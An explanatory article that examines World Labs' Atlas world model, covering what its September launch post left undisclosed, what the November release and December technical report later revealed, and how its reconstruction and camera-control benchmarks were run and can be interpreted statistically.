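# World Labs' Atlas launch: what was not disclosed, and how its benchmarks were run

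## What Atlas is and how such models are tested

Atlas is a world model, an AI model that generates or predicts an environment, in this case as images, video or 3D geometry seen from chosen viewpoints. World Labs, a company that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, introduced it on September 1, 2026 in a blog post, *Atlas: A World Model for Spatial Intelligence*. From a few photographs of a place, Atlas can produce a video that flies through it on a path no real camera took. World Labs reported there that Atlas had beaten more specialized models on two tests, both of which the company ran itself. It named no price, and Rubloff noted in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*, on the specialist site Radiancefields.com, that it published no paper, code or model card (a short standard document on a model's data, intended use, evaluation and limits).

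How much this matters depends on the reader. A film studio or robotics firm considering buying access needs to know what a minute of video costs and how often the model fails on ordinary footage, and a page of chosen demonstrations reveals little about either. A researcher who wants to repeat the tests needs the settings and the model itself. A rival whose model lost the comparison will want to know which version World Labs ran and whether it ran that version well. According to SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs debuts Atlas* (2026), the real test would come when users could try to replicate the results, for which World Labs had then given no date. A general release in November and a technical report in December have since closed some of the gaps.

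### The company and the timeline

Li is best known for ImageNet, the image database that helped make deep learning possible, according to Oreskovic's *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (2026). Her company works on what it calls spatial intelligence, AI that can perceive, generate and reason about three-dimensional space. World Labs had raised about $230 million before February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026). Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026) reported that the company then raised another $1 billion, including $200 million from the design-software maker Autodesk.

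World Labs opened an earlier world model, *Marble* (2025), to the general public in November 2025. Marble builds 3D scenes from text or image prompts, and World Labs intends Atlas to power future versions of it. In July 2026, World Labs bought a robotics company, SceniX. The chipmaker AMD, already an investor, then agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock.

The dates that matter for Atlas are these, the first four of them from World Labs' *Research & Insights* page:

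- September 1, 2026: World Labs introduces Atlas and opens early access to select partners.
- September 28: World Labs announces that it is joining AMD, where Li is to become chief scientist.
- November 5: World Labs puts out Frameboy, a demo for exploring Atlas scenes in real time.
- November 12: World Labs releases Atlas through web apps and developer APIs, the interfaces through which other software can call the model.
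- December 8: World Labs publishes a technical report and describes itself as now part of AMD.

### What goes in and what comes out

"World model" is a loose term, and World Labs has complained about this. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026) sorts such models by their output. A renderer produces pixels for people to look at, such as a drone shot over a city. A simulator produces geometry and physics that a program can compute on, such as a city that a virtual car can drive through. A planner produces actions, such as the next movement of a robot arm. In a launch-day Hacker News thread (johnsutor, 2026), a World Labs cofounder who posts as jcjohns placed Atlas somewhere between a renderer and a simulator. Atlas does not output robot actions, though its simulated scenes can help train a model that does.

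Atlas accepts text, images, camera poses and depth maps, and it treats a video as a sequence of images. A depth map is an image in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a color. A camera pose is the position and orientation of a camera in 3D space, such as 1.6 meters above the lawn, facing north and tilted ten degrees down. A sequence of poses makes a camera path. Atlas takes these poses as numbers (native camera input), whereas a user of an ordinary video model has to describe the movement in words, which the model may not follow. Google's Genie 3, another world model, takes keyboard commands, and the cofounder argued in johnsutor's thread that this leaves its users no clear way to shape the scene beyond the starting image and the text prompt.

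Atlas mainly generates video, up to one minute long at 1440p (frames 1,440 pixels high). It also generates still images and 360-degree panoramas. For work that needs geometry, it can produce a point cloud, which is a set of points marking where surfaces are in space, or a scene made of 3D Gaussian splats. *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces*, an article on Marble, describes splats as semi-transparent particles. Each is a soft colored blob with its own position, size and opacity. A hedge might consist of many thousands of overlapping green splats, which fill the gaps that a point cloud would leave between its points. An ordinary device can draw the splats quickly from any angle.

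One commenter in the same thread pointed out that splats have no solid surface for a character to collide with, which is a drawback for games and physics. World Labs' home page now lists a tool that converts splats into meshes, the connected surfaces that game engines use.

World Labs describes the design as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". "Multimodal" refers to the mix of data types. "Autoregressive" means that the model produces its output one piece at a time, each based on everything before it, much as a chatbot adds words to a sentence. "Diffusion" means that the model makes each piece by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps until an image remains. A transformer is the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. The model's context, the material on which it bases its output, is unusual because every image in it has a position in space.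 World Labs therefore calls it a spatial context.

### A garden, a cottage and a house

In one demonstration from the launch post, the input is a single photograph of a garden, taken from the ground, and the task is to show the scene from the air. This is novel view synthesis, which means producing an image of a scene from a viewpoint that no input image shows. For a moving shot, the user would specify a path of many poses rising from the lawn to above the rooftops. Atlas generates a frame for the first pose, conditioned on the photograph, and adds that frame to the context. It then generates the second frame from the photograph and the first frame, and continues this way along the path. Because each frame depends on the earlier ones, a tree in one view should still be there in the next.

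World Labs says that from one photograph, Atlas reproduced the garden accurately and made up the rest of the property. The company calls this "imagining", which means that the model fills the gap with something plausible, given its training and the part of the scene it has. When World Labs added a photograph of the cottage beside the garden, the real cottage appeared in the aerial view, but the house to the left was still invented. Adding a third photograph, of the main house, corrected that too, and the whole scene was then accurate. In a larger example, the company used between two and twenty-five ground-level photographs of Stanford University's Main Quad to produce flights high above the campus.

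The examples and the judgments of their accuracy are the company's own. They also show a problem with using the model on a real place, because an invented house can look as solid as a photographed one, and a viewer who has never been there can't tell them apart. In johnsutor's thread, the cofounder described a stricter mode in which Atlas predicts depth only for the pixels in the input photographs and leaves everything hidden from them blank. Photographs of one real space also have to overlap, so that software can work out from shared objects where each camera stood.

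When users want Atlas to invent a scene, they can place unrelated images in space by hand and let it generate what connects them. The cofounder said World Labs made its one-minute launch video this way from seven unrelated images. For robotics, the company filmed two large spaces with a phone, reconstructed each from 24 frames, and had Atlas generate the color and depth images that a robot's cameras would record as it moved through them. Atlas can handle some motion, such as cars in a street, but the cofounder named motion as an area to improve.

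### Two ways to test such a model

In the garden example, there is a right answer when three photographs are given but many acceptable ones when only one is. World Labs builds its December report, *Atlas: Autoregressive View Synthesis from Reconstruction to Generation*, around this difference, treating reconstruction and generation as two ends of a spectrum defined by how tightly the inputs constrain the output. Testing gets harder toward the generation end, because the invented parts of a scene have no real counterpart to measure them against.

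The usual solution there is to show people two models' outputs for the same task and ask them to choose one. A model's preference rate is the share of votes its output receives, so 50% means the raters had no overall preference. World Labs tested camera control this way, asking raters which video better followed the intended camera path.

A preference test can capture qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether a camera movement looks like the one the director wanted. With enough votes, and with raters who do not know which model made which video, it is decent evidence about the question they answered. But a vote does not record how much better one video is than the other, so a model that wins every comparison narrowly gets the same 100% score as one that wins every comparison by a wide margin. The preferred video may still be poor. The result also depends on the choice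 of rivals and on the instructions each model receives, which matters here because only Atlas received the camera path as numbers.

A rater watching a short clip would probably also miss errors in geometry. World Labs warned in its June essay that generated geometry can look correct and still have the wrong scale or surfaces that pass through each other.

Testers can measure reconstruction accuracy by comparing the model's prediction with a scene whose true shape is known, usually from a laser scanner or depth sensor. In World Labs' version of this test, the model receives several images with their camera poses and must produce a point map, which assigns each image pixel a point in 3D space. If a pixel shows the corner of a garden wall, the point map should place that pixel at the corner's actual position.

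World Labs scored the point maps by mean absolute relative error, or AbsRel, for which lower is better:

AbsRel = (1/N) × Σ (eᵢ / dᵢ)

Here N is the number of pixels, eᵢ is the gap between the predicted and the true point at pixel i, and dᵢ is the true distance. If a wall is 4 meters away and the model misses it by 10 centimeters, the relative error is 0.025. Missing a tree 20 meters away by 1 meter gives 0.05, and the average of the two is 0.0375. World Labs reports the figure multiplied by 1,000, so this would appear as 37.5. Dividing by distance keeps errors on faraway objects from dominating the score.

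This is much firmer evidence than a vote, since anyone with the same model, data and settings should get about the same number. But the average can hide a bad local failure. If 99 pixels in 100 are perfect and the error on the last equals its true distance, AbsRel is only 0.01, yet that error could matter to a robot if the pixel was the edge of a table. The test also covers only surfaces that appear in the input images, so a model could score very well and still invent a terrible back wall for the cottage or produce ugly video. Benchmarks for novel view synthesis cover some of what this test misses, usually by holding back a real photograph and comparing the model's version of that view with it.

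Both kinds of test rank a model against baselines, which are rival models run on the same test. An error of 37.5 is hard to interpret without them. It would be a good result if the best earlier model had an error of 60 on the same scenes, but not if a free model had an error of 20.

A baseline is harder to interpret when it is identified only by the model's name, because developers often produce several checkpoints under one name. A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The World Labs technical report, for example, distinguishes the main Atlas model from Atlas-3D, a version trained further on depth data, and the two may score differently on a geometry test. A table that lists only "Atlas" would not show which version was tested.

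The remaining risk is benchmark contamination, in which test material, or close copies of it, gets into the training data and scores overstate performance on new data. Suppose a benchmark includes a particular courtyard, and the training set contains other photographs of that courtyard together with its measured depth. The model may then reproduce the courtyard partly from memory, and do noticeably worse on a courtyard it wasn't trained on. Contamination can inflate a baseline's score as easily as that of the model being promoted. Outsiders can seldom rule it out without knowing the training data, which World Labs described in the launch post only as "a large diverse corpus of multimodal data".

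## What the launch post left out and what World Labs published later

World Labs' September launch post did not disclose Atlas's training data, its size, the computing power used to train it, its price, its release date or the names of the company's partners. World Labs released no paper, code or model card with the post, and nobody outside the company could download the trained weights. The post showed the two benchmark results as charts, without the outputs or evaluation code behind them.

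Still, the post was more technical than this list suggests. World Labs identified Atlas as a rectified flow model, a type of diffusion model with a simple recipe. In training, the developer mixes a real image x with random noise ε in varying proportions:

z = (1 − t)x + tε

The mixture z is the clean image at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The network receives z and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and takes a series of small steps in the opposite direction. More steps usually give a better image but take longer. Atlas does this on compressed versions of images, which takes much less computation than working on raw pixels.

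A specialist could learn a fair amount from this, but parts of the description covered techniques that a model of this type could use. For example, World Labs wrote that Atlas "can make use of" distillation, which trains a model to reach a good image in fewer steps, but did not say whether it had distilled the launch version.

In the camera-control test, the rival models received the camera path as text. World Labs acknowledged that more sophisticated prompts might have helped some of them.

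### What readers could not work out

Without a paper, readers could not tell why Atlas performed as it did. The phrase "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer" fits many designs and doesn't specify how the model handles camera positions or what data it is trained on. If Atlas beats another model, researchers deciding which ideas to copy need to know whether the reason is a better design or just more data and computing power.

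Without the code and weights, nobody outside the company could run Atlas on their own machine, repeat a test with the same settings, or keep a fixed copy. A company that hosts a model can replace it with a newer version under the same name, and a result from one month may then be impossible to reproduce the next.

The parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the network, gives a rough idea of the hardware a model needs and what it costs to run. It also helps make comparisons fair, because beating a model of the same size is better evidence for a design than beating one a tenth as large. Training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, serves a similar purpose, and some AI laws use it to set their thresholds.

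World Labs described the training data only as a large, diverse corpus. It also said that it had pretrained Atlas from scratch, which means the model did not start from the weights of another company's video model. But readers could not tell where the images came from, whether World Labs had the rights to them, or how much of the material was computer-generated.

World Labs' own demonstrations include aerial views of Stanford's Main Quad, a much-photographed place. If the training data contained other pictures of it, those views are a poor guide to how Atlas handles an ordinary building that few people have photographed. World Labs could settle the question by listing its training sources or by demonstrating Atlas on a site it had verifiably kept out of training.

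The launch post has no section on known failures or unsuitable uses, which a model card would normally cover. A cofounder named motion as an area to improve, but only in a reply on Hacker News, where most potential customers would never look. The launch post also says only that the one-minute demonstration video was made from "a small number of reference images". World Labs gave the exact number, seven, the same day in a thread on X, *Introducing Atlas* (2026).

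For buyers, the worst gaps were the price, the release date and the partners' names. World Labs offered early access to "select partners" and invited others to apply, but it named no partners, so buyers could not ask an outside user how often Atlas failed or how many attempts a usable shot took. By contrast, when the company opened its earlier model, Marble, to developers in January, *Announcing the World API* described how specific customers were using it. One was Fenestra, which turns architects' sketches and images into spaces that clients can walk through.

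Finally, World Labs did not release the evaluation code or the outputs. Its reconstruction chart gives separate scores for seven datasets, which is better than a single average, but without the predicted point maps, readers could not see where in a scene the errors were. For the camera-control test, readers did not have the prompts given to the rival models or the videos the raters compared, so they could not tell whether a losing video had ignored the camera path or followed it slightly less well.

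### Public access in November

The public could first use a form of Atlas on November 5. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) introduced a browser demo in which the user steers a camera through a scene while a cloud server generates up to 15 frames a second. The demo offers a selected list of scenes, including famous landmarks. Viewfinder, a web app in which users build scenes from their own images, was still in closed beta then.

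Frameboy gives limited evidence about Atlas because it runs a variant that World Labs heavily optimized for speed. A flaw seen in Frameboy, such as a wobbling wall, may or may not appear in the full model. World Labs also chose the scenes, so visitors cannot use Frameboy to test how Atlas performs on a badly lit kitchen or blurry phone pictures.

The full release followed a week later. World Labs described it as a way for users to generate and reconstruct worlds and use them in their own work through its tools and developer APIs. The company's home page now lists Viewfinder as available. According to World Labs, the other tools include Chisel, for shaping a scene from simple blocks, and Relight, for changing the lighting of splats. Developers can also connect Atlas to software such as Blender, a free 3D graphics program.

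Outsiders can now test Atlas on their own photographs through the API, which is more informative than demonstrations chosen by the company. However, this access does not reveal what is in the training data or whether the API runs the same version that World Labs tested in September.

The home page advertises the API without giving a price, although World Labs publishes detailed prices for Marble. World Labs' *Pricing* lists 1,250 credits for a dollar and 1,580 credits, or about $1.26, for an ordinary Marble world made from a photograph. A rough draft costs 18 cents, and exporting a high-quality mesh adds $2.80. The charge for Marble 1.1 Plus depends on the size of the world, and the company reports that customers' charges through June 25, 2026 averaged $1.71, with a maximum of $2.48.

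These figures don't apply to Atlas, because Marble charges for each finished world and an Atlas customer may want a minute of video. Continuous generation is probably more expensive, since World Labs acknowledged that Frameboy needs a powerful server and is "not cheap compared to local rendering methods". A film studio would want to know the price of a finished minute, including discarded attempts.

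### How Atlas works, according to the December report

The technical report, dated December 8, 2026, describes much of the design missing from the launch post. World Labs treats every task as a sequence of blocks, such as pieces of text, images or depth maps. The user supplies the first blocks and Atlas continues the sequence. The same network can therefore generate a scene by following a photograph with new views, or reconstruct one by following several photographs with depth maps. It predicts a depth map in a single step but produces its other outputs by gradually removing noise.

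#### Block-causal attention

Inside the network, each block consists of many tokens. For an image, a token is a list of numbers that represents a small part of the picture. Attention is the operation that lets the network use information from one token when it processes another. For each token the network computes a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The better the query of token i matches the key of token j, the more of token j's value flows into token i. In the standard formula, the weight is

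wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where q is a query, k is a key, d is their length, and the sum runs over all the tokens that token i is allowed to use.

Atlas uses a block-causal mask, which lets each token use the tokens in its own block and all earlier blocks, but none from later blocks. In the garden example, the photograph is block 1 and the first two aerial frames are blocks 2 and 3. Every part of the second aerial frame can draw on the photograph, the first aerial frame and the rest of the second frame, but the first aerial frame cannot draw on the second.

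Once a frame is finished, nothing that comes later can change its keys and values, so the system computes them once and stores them. This is called key-value caching, and chatbots use it too. If Atlas takes 20 denoising steps to make the fiftieth block of a sequence, caching lets it process only that block at each step instead of processing the 49 earlier blocks again as well.

The drawback is that Atlas cannot go back and correct a frame. If it invents a door in the tenth frame, the sixtieth must stay consistent with that door, even if a wall would have made more sense by then. Many video models avoid this by working on all the frames of a clip together, but they have to fix the clip's length in advance and cannot respond to a user steering the camera.

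#### Training on clean frames

A model that builds each frame on earlier ones has to be trained to do so. One existing method, diffusion forcing, adds a separate amount of noise to each frame of a training video, and the model learns to clean up frame 3 using noisy versions of frames 1 and 2. This differs slightly from actual use, where frames 1 and 2 are already clean when the model starts on frame 3.

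World Labs removes this mismatch with teacher forcing. The training sequence holds two copies of each frame, one clean and one noisy. When the model works on the noisy copy of frame 3, it draws on the clean copies of frames 1 and 2, as it will in use. World Labs estimates that with the extra copies, one training step takes about as much computation as two ordinary steps.

Another mismatch between training and use remains, and language models have it too. The clean frames in training come from real footage, but in use they are the model's own output, including its mistakes. If a fence comes out slightly bent in frame 20, the model uses that bent fence to generate frame 21, so small errors can build up along a camera path. A long flight through a scene is therefore a much harder test of Atlas than a short one.

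#### Cameras and scale

The report's main new component is RICE, which encodes a camera's position, direction and lens as numbers that the attention operation can use. *MeRoPE* (Shen, 2026) describes a common approach to this kind of encoding, in which the model receives the camera's pose and a viewing ray for each token. A viewing ray is the line from the camera through one point of the image into the scene.

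For an ordinary lens, a pixel's ray points in the direction (u, v, f), where u and v are the pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the center of the image and f is the focal length, all in pixels. In an image 1,280 pixels wide with a focal length of 640, the rays at the left and right edges point 45 degrees away from the center, so the camera covers a 90-degree view. A fisheye lens or a 360-degree panorama, which includes what is behind the camera, needs different formulas. World Labs says RICE handles arbitrary cameras. That allows Atlas to learn from more kinds of footage and to combine them.

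A separate difficulty is that a single photograph doesn't fix the scale of a scene. A photograph of a house and a photograph of a perfect doll's house can be identical, because an object ten times as large and ten times as far away covers the same pixels. Suppose a user supplies one photograph and asks for the view from a camera one unit to the right, where a unit is a meter. The picture should barely change if the photograph shows a real house, but the camera would move past the edge of a doll's house. Two photographs taken from known positions would fix the scale, because the distance between the cameras is known.

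World Labs resolves this ambiguity for a single view with what it calls scale anchors. They probably matter a good deal for the camera-control test, where every trial began from one image. They also help with training data, because footage from ordinary cameras rarely comes with measured distances.

The units can also cause problems in the encoding. Shen found that in some existing schemes, the numbers inside the attention operation grow without limit as the camera moves farther in physical space, so a drive down a long street can push them far outside the normal range. Shen's encoding avoids this by turning distances into rotations, which change a vector's direction but not its length. Atlas is a different system, but any model that accepts camera paths measured in real distances has to handle the same problem.

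Images in Atlas can also carry a timestamp, with or without a camera pose. Frames from one moving phone differ in both time and position, while frames from several phones filming the same jump can share a time and differ only in position. This lets a user ask for a frozen moment from a new angle. In September, World Labs had shown such shots, made with three to five ordinary cameras, but had not explained how Atlas represented time.

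#### Size and context

The final model has 14 billion parameters and a native context of 128 views at 1280×720 pixels. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights alone would take 28 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most consumer graphics cards have. The stored keys and values need additional memory.

Inputs and outputs share the 128 places in the context, so a user who supplies 100 photographs leaves room for 28 new views. At 24 frames a second, 128 views make a little over five seconds of video, whereas the one-minute video in the September claims would have 1,440 frames. Each of those frames would also have four times as many pixels as one of the views, if the video is 1440p in the usual widescreen shape.

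Atlas must therefore go beyond its native format to produce the advertised minute. It could drop older views from the context, and a separate step could enlarge the frames. Either would be a reasonable engineering choice, but a view that has left the context can no longer constrain later frames, so a courtyard might look different when the camera returns to it. World Labs lists long rollouts as a separate capability in the December report. A buyer who needs long takes should test them separately, using a camera path that returns to its starting point.

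#### Depth as a second stage

In September, World Labs presented Atlas as one model that handled images and 3D geometry natively. In December, it said that Atlas first learns from images and video, and that further training on smaller depth datasets produces Atlas-3D, which also predicts depth maps and Gaussian splats. World Labs reports that the image and video stages both improved the later 3D predictions.

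This is a sensible way to build such a model, since ordinary video is much more plentiful than footage with measured depth. In September, however, World Labs wrote that Atlas had beaten the specialist reconstruction models "despite its generality". If the model in that test had also gone through a stage of depth training, as Atlas-3D has, it was partly a specialist itself.

### The scaling claim

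In September, World Labs made one large claim that readers could not check. It said it had trained a series of models of increasing size and compute, and that each new level of compute "unlocked new model capabilities". World Labs concluded that future models would keep improving as it scaled them up. Investors and customers might care more about this prediction than about either benchmark, because it applies to everything the company will build next.

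The usual evidence for such a claim is a scaling curve. The developer trains several models with the same method, measures each on the same held-back data, and plots the error against the compute. If the points fall on a smooth line, that is some reason to expect further gains from a larger model, and the line shows how quickly the gains are shrinking. A good curve lists the model size and amount of data behind each point, so that others can tell what caused the improvement.

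"Unlocked new capabilities" is much vaguer. It could mean that a larger model rendered readable text for the first time, or that someone at the company looked at the outputs and found them better. It is also unclear what else changed between models. Teams normally improve their data and methods during development, so a later model may be better for those reasons. World Labs did not give the number of models, their sizes or their scores.

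In November, World Labs described Atlas as much larger than RTFM, its real-time model from 2025, and as trained on "orders of magnitude more data", but again gave no figures. The December report gives the size of the final model, but its abstract and introduction don't include a scaling curve or the sizes of the smaller models. The finding that image and video pretraining helps 3D prediction is useful, but it concerns the kind of training data and doesn't show what happens when compute increases tenfold.

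The parameter count is not enough to estimate the training compute either. A common rule of thumb for transformers puts it at about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. With 14 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, that is 8.4 × 10²² operations. Ten trillion tokens would give ten times as much, and the extra copies in teacher forcing would raise both figures. Until World Labs publishes D or the total compute, an outside estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

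I think Atlas quite likely improved with scale, as most models of this kind have. But the September statement gives no basis for estimating how much better the next one will be.

### The promised weights and the AMD deal

In December World Labs said it planned to release the code and model weights in early 2027. Once it does, outsiders will be able to run an unchanging version of Atlas, repeat the September tests and look for cases where it fails. They could also train it further on their own footage, if the license permits.

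When World Labs (2026) announced its agreed sale to AMD on September 28, it committed to "widely accessible open models" as part of a shared system of hardware and software. It expected the sale to close by the end of the year, subject to regulatory approval. The launch post, published four weeks before the announcement, did not promise open weights.

AMD has a commercial reason to give the model away. Oreskovic described the deal as a new part of AMD's competition with Nvidia, the larger maker of AI chips. A company that sells access to a model loses business when anyone can download it, but a chipmaker can gain, especially if the model runs well on its own chips. World Labs had been working with AMD since 2025 on training and running models on AMD hardware. AMD's interest makes the promise more believable than it would have been from an independent startup that depended on API fees. It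 also gives outsiders a reason to check whether the released code runs equally well on other companies' chips.

When World Labs announced the plan, it did not specify which model weights or code it would release. The weights could be for the main model, Atlas-3D, the fast variant in Frameboy, or all three. The code could be just a short program for running the model, or it could include the training and evaluation code as well. If World Labs released only the main model, researchers could study its videos but might be unable to repeat the reconstruction test. An early 2027 release may also contain a newer checkpoint than the one used for the September charts, in which case a different score would not show that the original was wrong.

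### Which robotics results belong to Atlas

The launch post also showed two kinds of robotics work, navigation and manipulation. In the navigation examples, Atlas rebuilt the space and supplied the robot's camera images. World Labs wrote in the caption only that Atlas "aids in simulating robot navigation", so other software presumably handled the robot's movements.

Simulating manipulation, the handling of objects, requires physics. If a simulated gripper pulls on a cable, the simulation has to compute how the cable bends and whether it slips, which depends on weight, stiffness and friction. Atlas works with text, images, camera poses and depth maps, none of which includes a friction coefficient. World Labs again worded its claim carefully, writing that Atlas "aids in building" a simulation in which objects move and interact. But in the caption a few lines later, it credits Atlas with enabling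 the whole process, for rigid, jointed and soft objects.

When World Labs bought the robotics company SceniX in July, it promised to share more about SceniX's technology. A week later, five weeks before the Atlas launch, it published *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), which describes a "real-to-sim-to-real" engine. The team records a real task, including the robot, the objects and some demonstrations, and rebuilds it as an interactive simulation. It checks the simulation by having the real and simulated robots carry out the same sequence of actions and comparing the results. It then varies the lighting, clutter, physics and object positions, trains a control policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) on these variations, and runs the policy on a physical robot.

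Policies trained with no real-world data ran for an hour without human help on five tasks, such as plugging in cables and picking single pencils out of a pile. In a separate experiment, the team had a two-armed robot pass a cube from one hand to the other and tested each version of the policy in 2,000 simulated and 100 real trials. The policies that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot. Half of the real trials used cube positions outside the range in the training data, which left 50 trials per condition. With that few trials, a policy that truly succeeds 80% of the time could easily score 70% or 90%, so the real-world ranking of two similar policies is uncertain. Large differences would still be visible.

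These results come from the engine. In July, World Labs wrote that it combined environments generated by world models with robotic simulation, but it did not name Atlas as one of those models. In September, it showed robot manipulation without mentioning SceniX or the engine. Atlas most likely supplied the look and shape of the scenes in the September examples, and the SceniX technology supplied the physics, but World Labs has not explained the division. World Labs lists dynamic scenes and depth prediction among the capabilities at the top of its December report, but not robot manipulation.

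A robotics firm should therefore ask which product it would be buying, because access to Atlas may give it realistic camera images of a warehouse but no way to simulate a robot picking up a box. A useful experiment would be to train the same policy twice, once with scenes from Atlas and once with scenes from a conventional 3D scan, and compare how often each version succeeds on the real robot.

### The gaps, item by item

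The November column in the table is based on World Labs' home page and its summary of the release, and the December column on the opening sections of the technical report. A dash means that the column's source material does not mention the item. The last column lists information missing from all of these sources.

| Item | September 1 | November 12 | December 8 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
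| Paper | None | — | Technical report | Nothing |
| Architecture | Outline | — | Attention, training method, cameras, scale | Working code to check it against |
| Model card | None | — | — | A standard account of failures and limits |
| Code | None | Developer APIs | Planned for early 2027 | The code, and what it will include |
| Weights | None | Hosted access only | Planned for early 2027 | The weights, their license, and which versions |
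| Parameter count | None | — | 14 billion | Sizes of the smaller models |
| Training compute | None | — | — | Any figure |
| Training data | "Large diverse corpus" | — | Images and video, then smaller depth datasets | Sources and amounts |
| Price | None | No figure on the home page | — | Cost of a minute of video |
| Availability | Early access, no date | Web apps and APIs | — | Nothing |
| Partners | Unnamed | — | — | Names of early-access partners |
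| Evaluation code and outputs | Charts only | — | Code planned, contents unspecified | Prompts, videos and predicted point maps |
| Scaling evidence | A claim without a curve | — | — | Scores at several levels of compute |
| Robotics | Navigation and manipulation examples | — | Manipulation not among the listed capabilities | What Atlas did and what the SceniX engine did |

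## The camera-control test against five video models

World Labs' first test compared how well Atlas and five AI video generators move the camera where the user wants. Raters preferred Atlas to each of the five, by margins from three to one to almost sixteen to one. But only Atlas received the camera path as numbers, so the test compared two ways of giving instructions as well as six models.

### How a trial worked

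World Labs started each trial with one image and a sequence of one to three camera movements from filmmaking, such as a pan, a truck or a crane shot. In a pan, the camera stays in place and turns left or right. In a truck, it moves sideways, and in a crane shot it moves up or down. A trial might start with a photograph of a kitchen and have the camera truck to the right past the table, rise toward the ceiling and then pan left to the window.

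World Labs then gave each model the image and the path. It encoded the path in Atlas's native camera format and described it to the other models in the text prompt, using standard cinematic terms. Third-party raters judged which model better followed the intended path.

Suppose the camera in the kitchen scene trucks right 1.2 meters in two seconds. At 24 frames a second, Atlas would get 48 poses, each 2.5 centimeters to the right of the one before. Another model might get the sentence "The camera trucks right, then cranes up, then pans left." That sentence doesn't specify the distance, the speed, or when each movement ends and the next begins. The real prompts, which World Labs did not publish, may have been more detailed.

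The raters' job was harder than it sounds, because a pan and a truck can look alike. What separates them is parallax: when a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift across the picture more than distant ones. For an ordinary lens, the shift in pixels is

shift = f × Δx / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels, Δx is the distance the camera moves and Z is how far away the object is. With a focal length of 640, moving the camera 10 centimeters shifts a cup one meter away by 64 pixels and a wall four meters away by only 16. In a pan, distance makes no difference, so a cup and the patch of wall right behind it move together. A rater who doesn't know to look for this could easily accept a pan as a truck. World Labs did not describe the raters' training or experience.

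### The five results

World Labs published one preference rate for each rival. The last two columns of this table are conversions of it.

| Rival model | Chose Atlas | Odds in favor of Atlas | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 75% | 3.0 to 1 | 191 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 81% | 4.3 to 1 | 252 |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | 86% | 6.1 to 1 | 315 |
| FLUX 3 | 93% | 13.3 to 1 | 449 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 94% | 15.7 to 1 | 478 |

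Elo is a rating system from chess that many public leaderboards have adapted for AI models. If one side wins a share p of the contests, the gap between the two ratings is

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

For MiniMax H3, p / (1 − p) is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, which gives a gap of 191 points. The gap for Seedance 2.5 is 478 points. The conversion is useful because percentages near 100 look closer together than they are in Elo terms. Going from 93% to 94% adds 29 Elo points, while going from 75% to 76% adds only 9.

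Elo scores also imply a result for a matchup that World Labs did not report. If MiniMax H3 trails Atlas by 191 points and Seedance 2.5 trails Atlas by 478, MiniMax H3 should beat Seedance 2.5 in about 84% of votes on the same task. This assumes that a single underlying skill decides every vote, which may be wrong. One model might lose because it ignores the prompt, and another because it moves the camera correctly but too slowly.

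### How precise the percentages are

World Labs did not publish the number of raters, trials or votes, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. They can only see how it would vary. For a preference rate p from n independent votes, the usual 95% margin is about

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 votes, a rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 66% to 84%. With 1,000 votes, the margin falls to about 2.7 points.

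Votes about the same pair of videos are not independent, though. If Atlas follows the path through the kitchen and MiniMax H3 drifts toward the ceiling, ten raters will mostly agree, so the tenth vote adds little. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of votes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per pair and ρ measures how strongly votes on the same pair agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (completely).

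If 1,000 votes are spread over 100 pairs, with ten votes each and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The votes are then equivalent to about 182 independent ones, and the margin is 6.3 points. If the same votes covered only 20 pairs, with 50 votes each, they would be equivalent to about 39 independent votes, and the margin would be roughly 14 points. The number of different images and paths can therefore matter more than the number of votes.

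Chance is still a poor explanation for Atlas's lead. Even in 20 independent trials, two equally good models would split 15 to 5 or wider, in either direction, only about 4% of the time. The ranking of the rivals is much less certain. With 1,000 independent votes for each comparison, the margin of error on the difference between FLUX 3 and Seedance 2.5 would be about 2.2 points, more than the one point that separates them. The six-point difference between MiniMax H3 and Gemini Omni Flash would be convincing with 1,000 votes each but not with 100.

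### Numbers against words

The more serious problem is that the votes don't show why an ordinary video model lost a trial. It may have rendered the camera movement badly, or the sentence it received may not have contained the information it needed. Extra votes would not separate these two causes.

A simple model gives an idea of how much the second cause could explain. Suppose Atlas and a rival are equally good at rendering any path they have understood, but the rival misunderstands the text in a share m of the trials. Raters always choose Atlas in those trials and split evenly in the rest. The preference rate for Atlas is then

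p = m + (1 − m) / 2 = (1 + m) / 2

Even with no advantage in rendering, Atlas would get 75% of the votes, exactly its result against MiniMax H3, if the rival produced the wrong camera movement for half of the descriptions. To explain Atlas's 94% against Seedance 2.5 the same way, Seedance would have to get 88% of the descriptions wrong. That seems high for instructions as simple as "pan left", but it is possible if raters also considered distance and timing.

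World Labs did not explain how the raters learned the intended path, and a lot depends on this. If they read the same description as the video models, any reasonable truck to the right should have satisfied them, and the missing distance would have had little effect on the rivals' scores. That would be a fairly good test of whether models follow film terms. If the raters watched a preview of the exact path, they could have marked a rival down for moving 60 centimeters when the description never specified 120, and the rivals could have matched the path only by luck.

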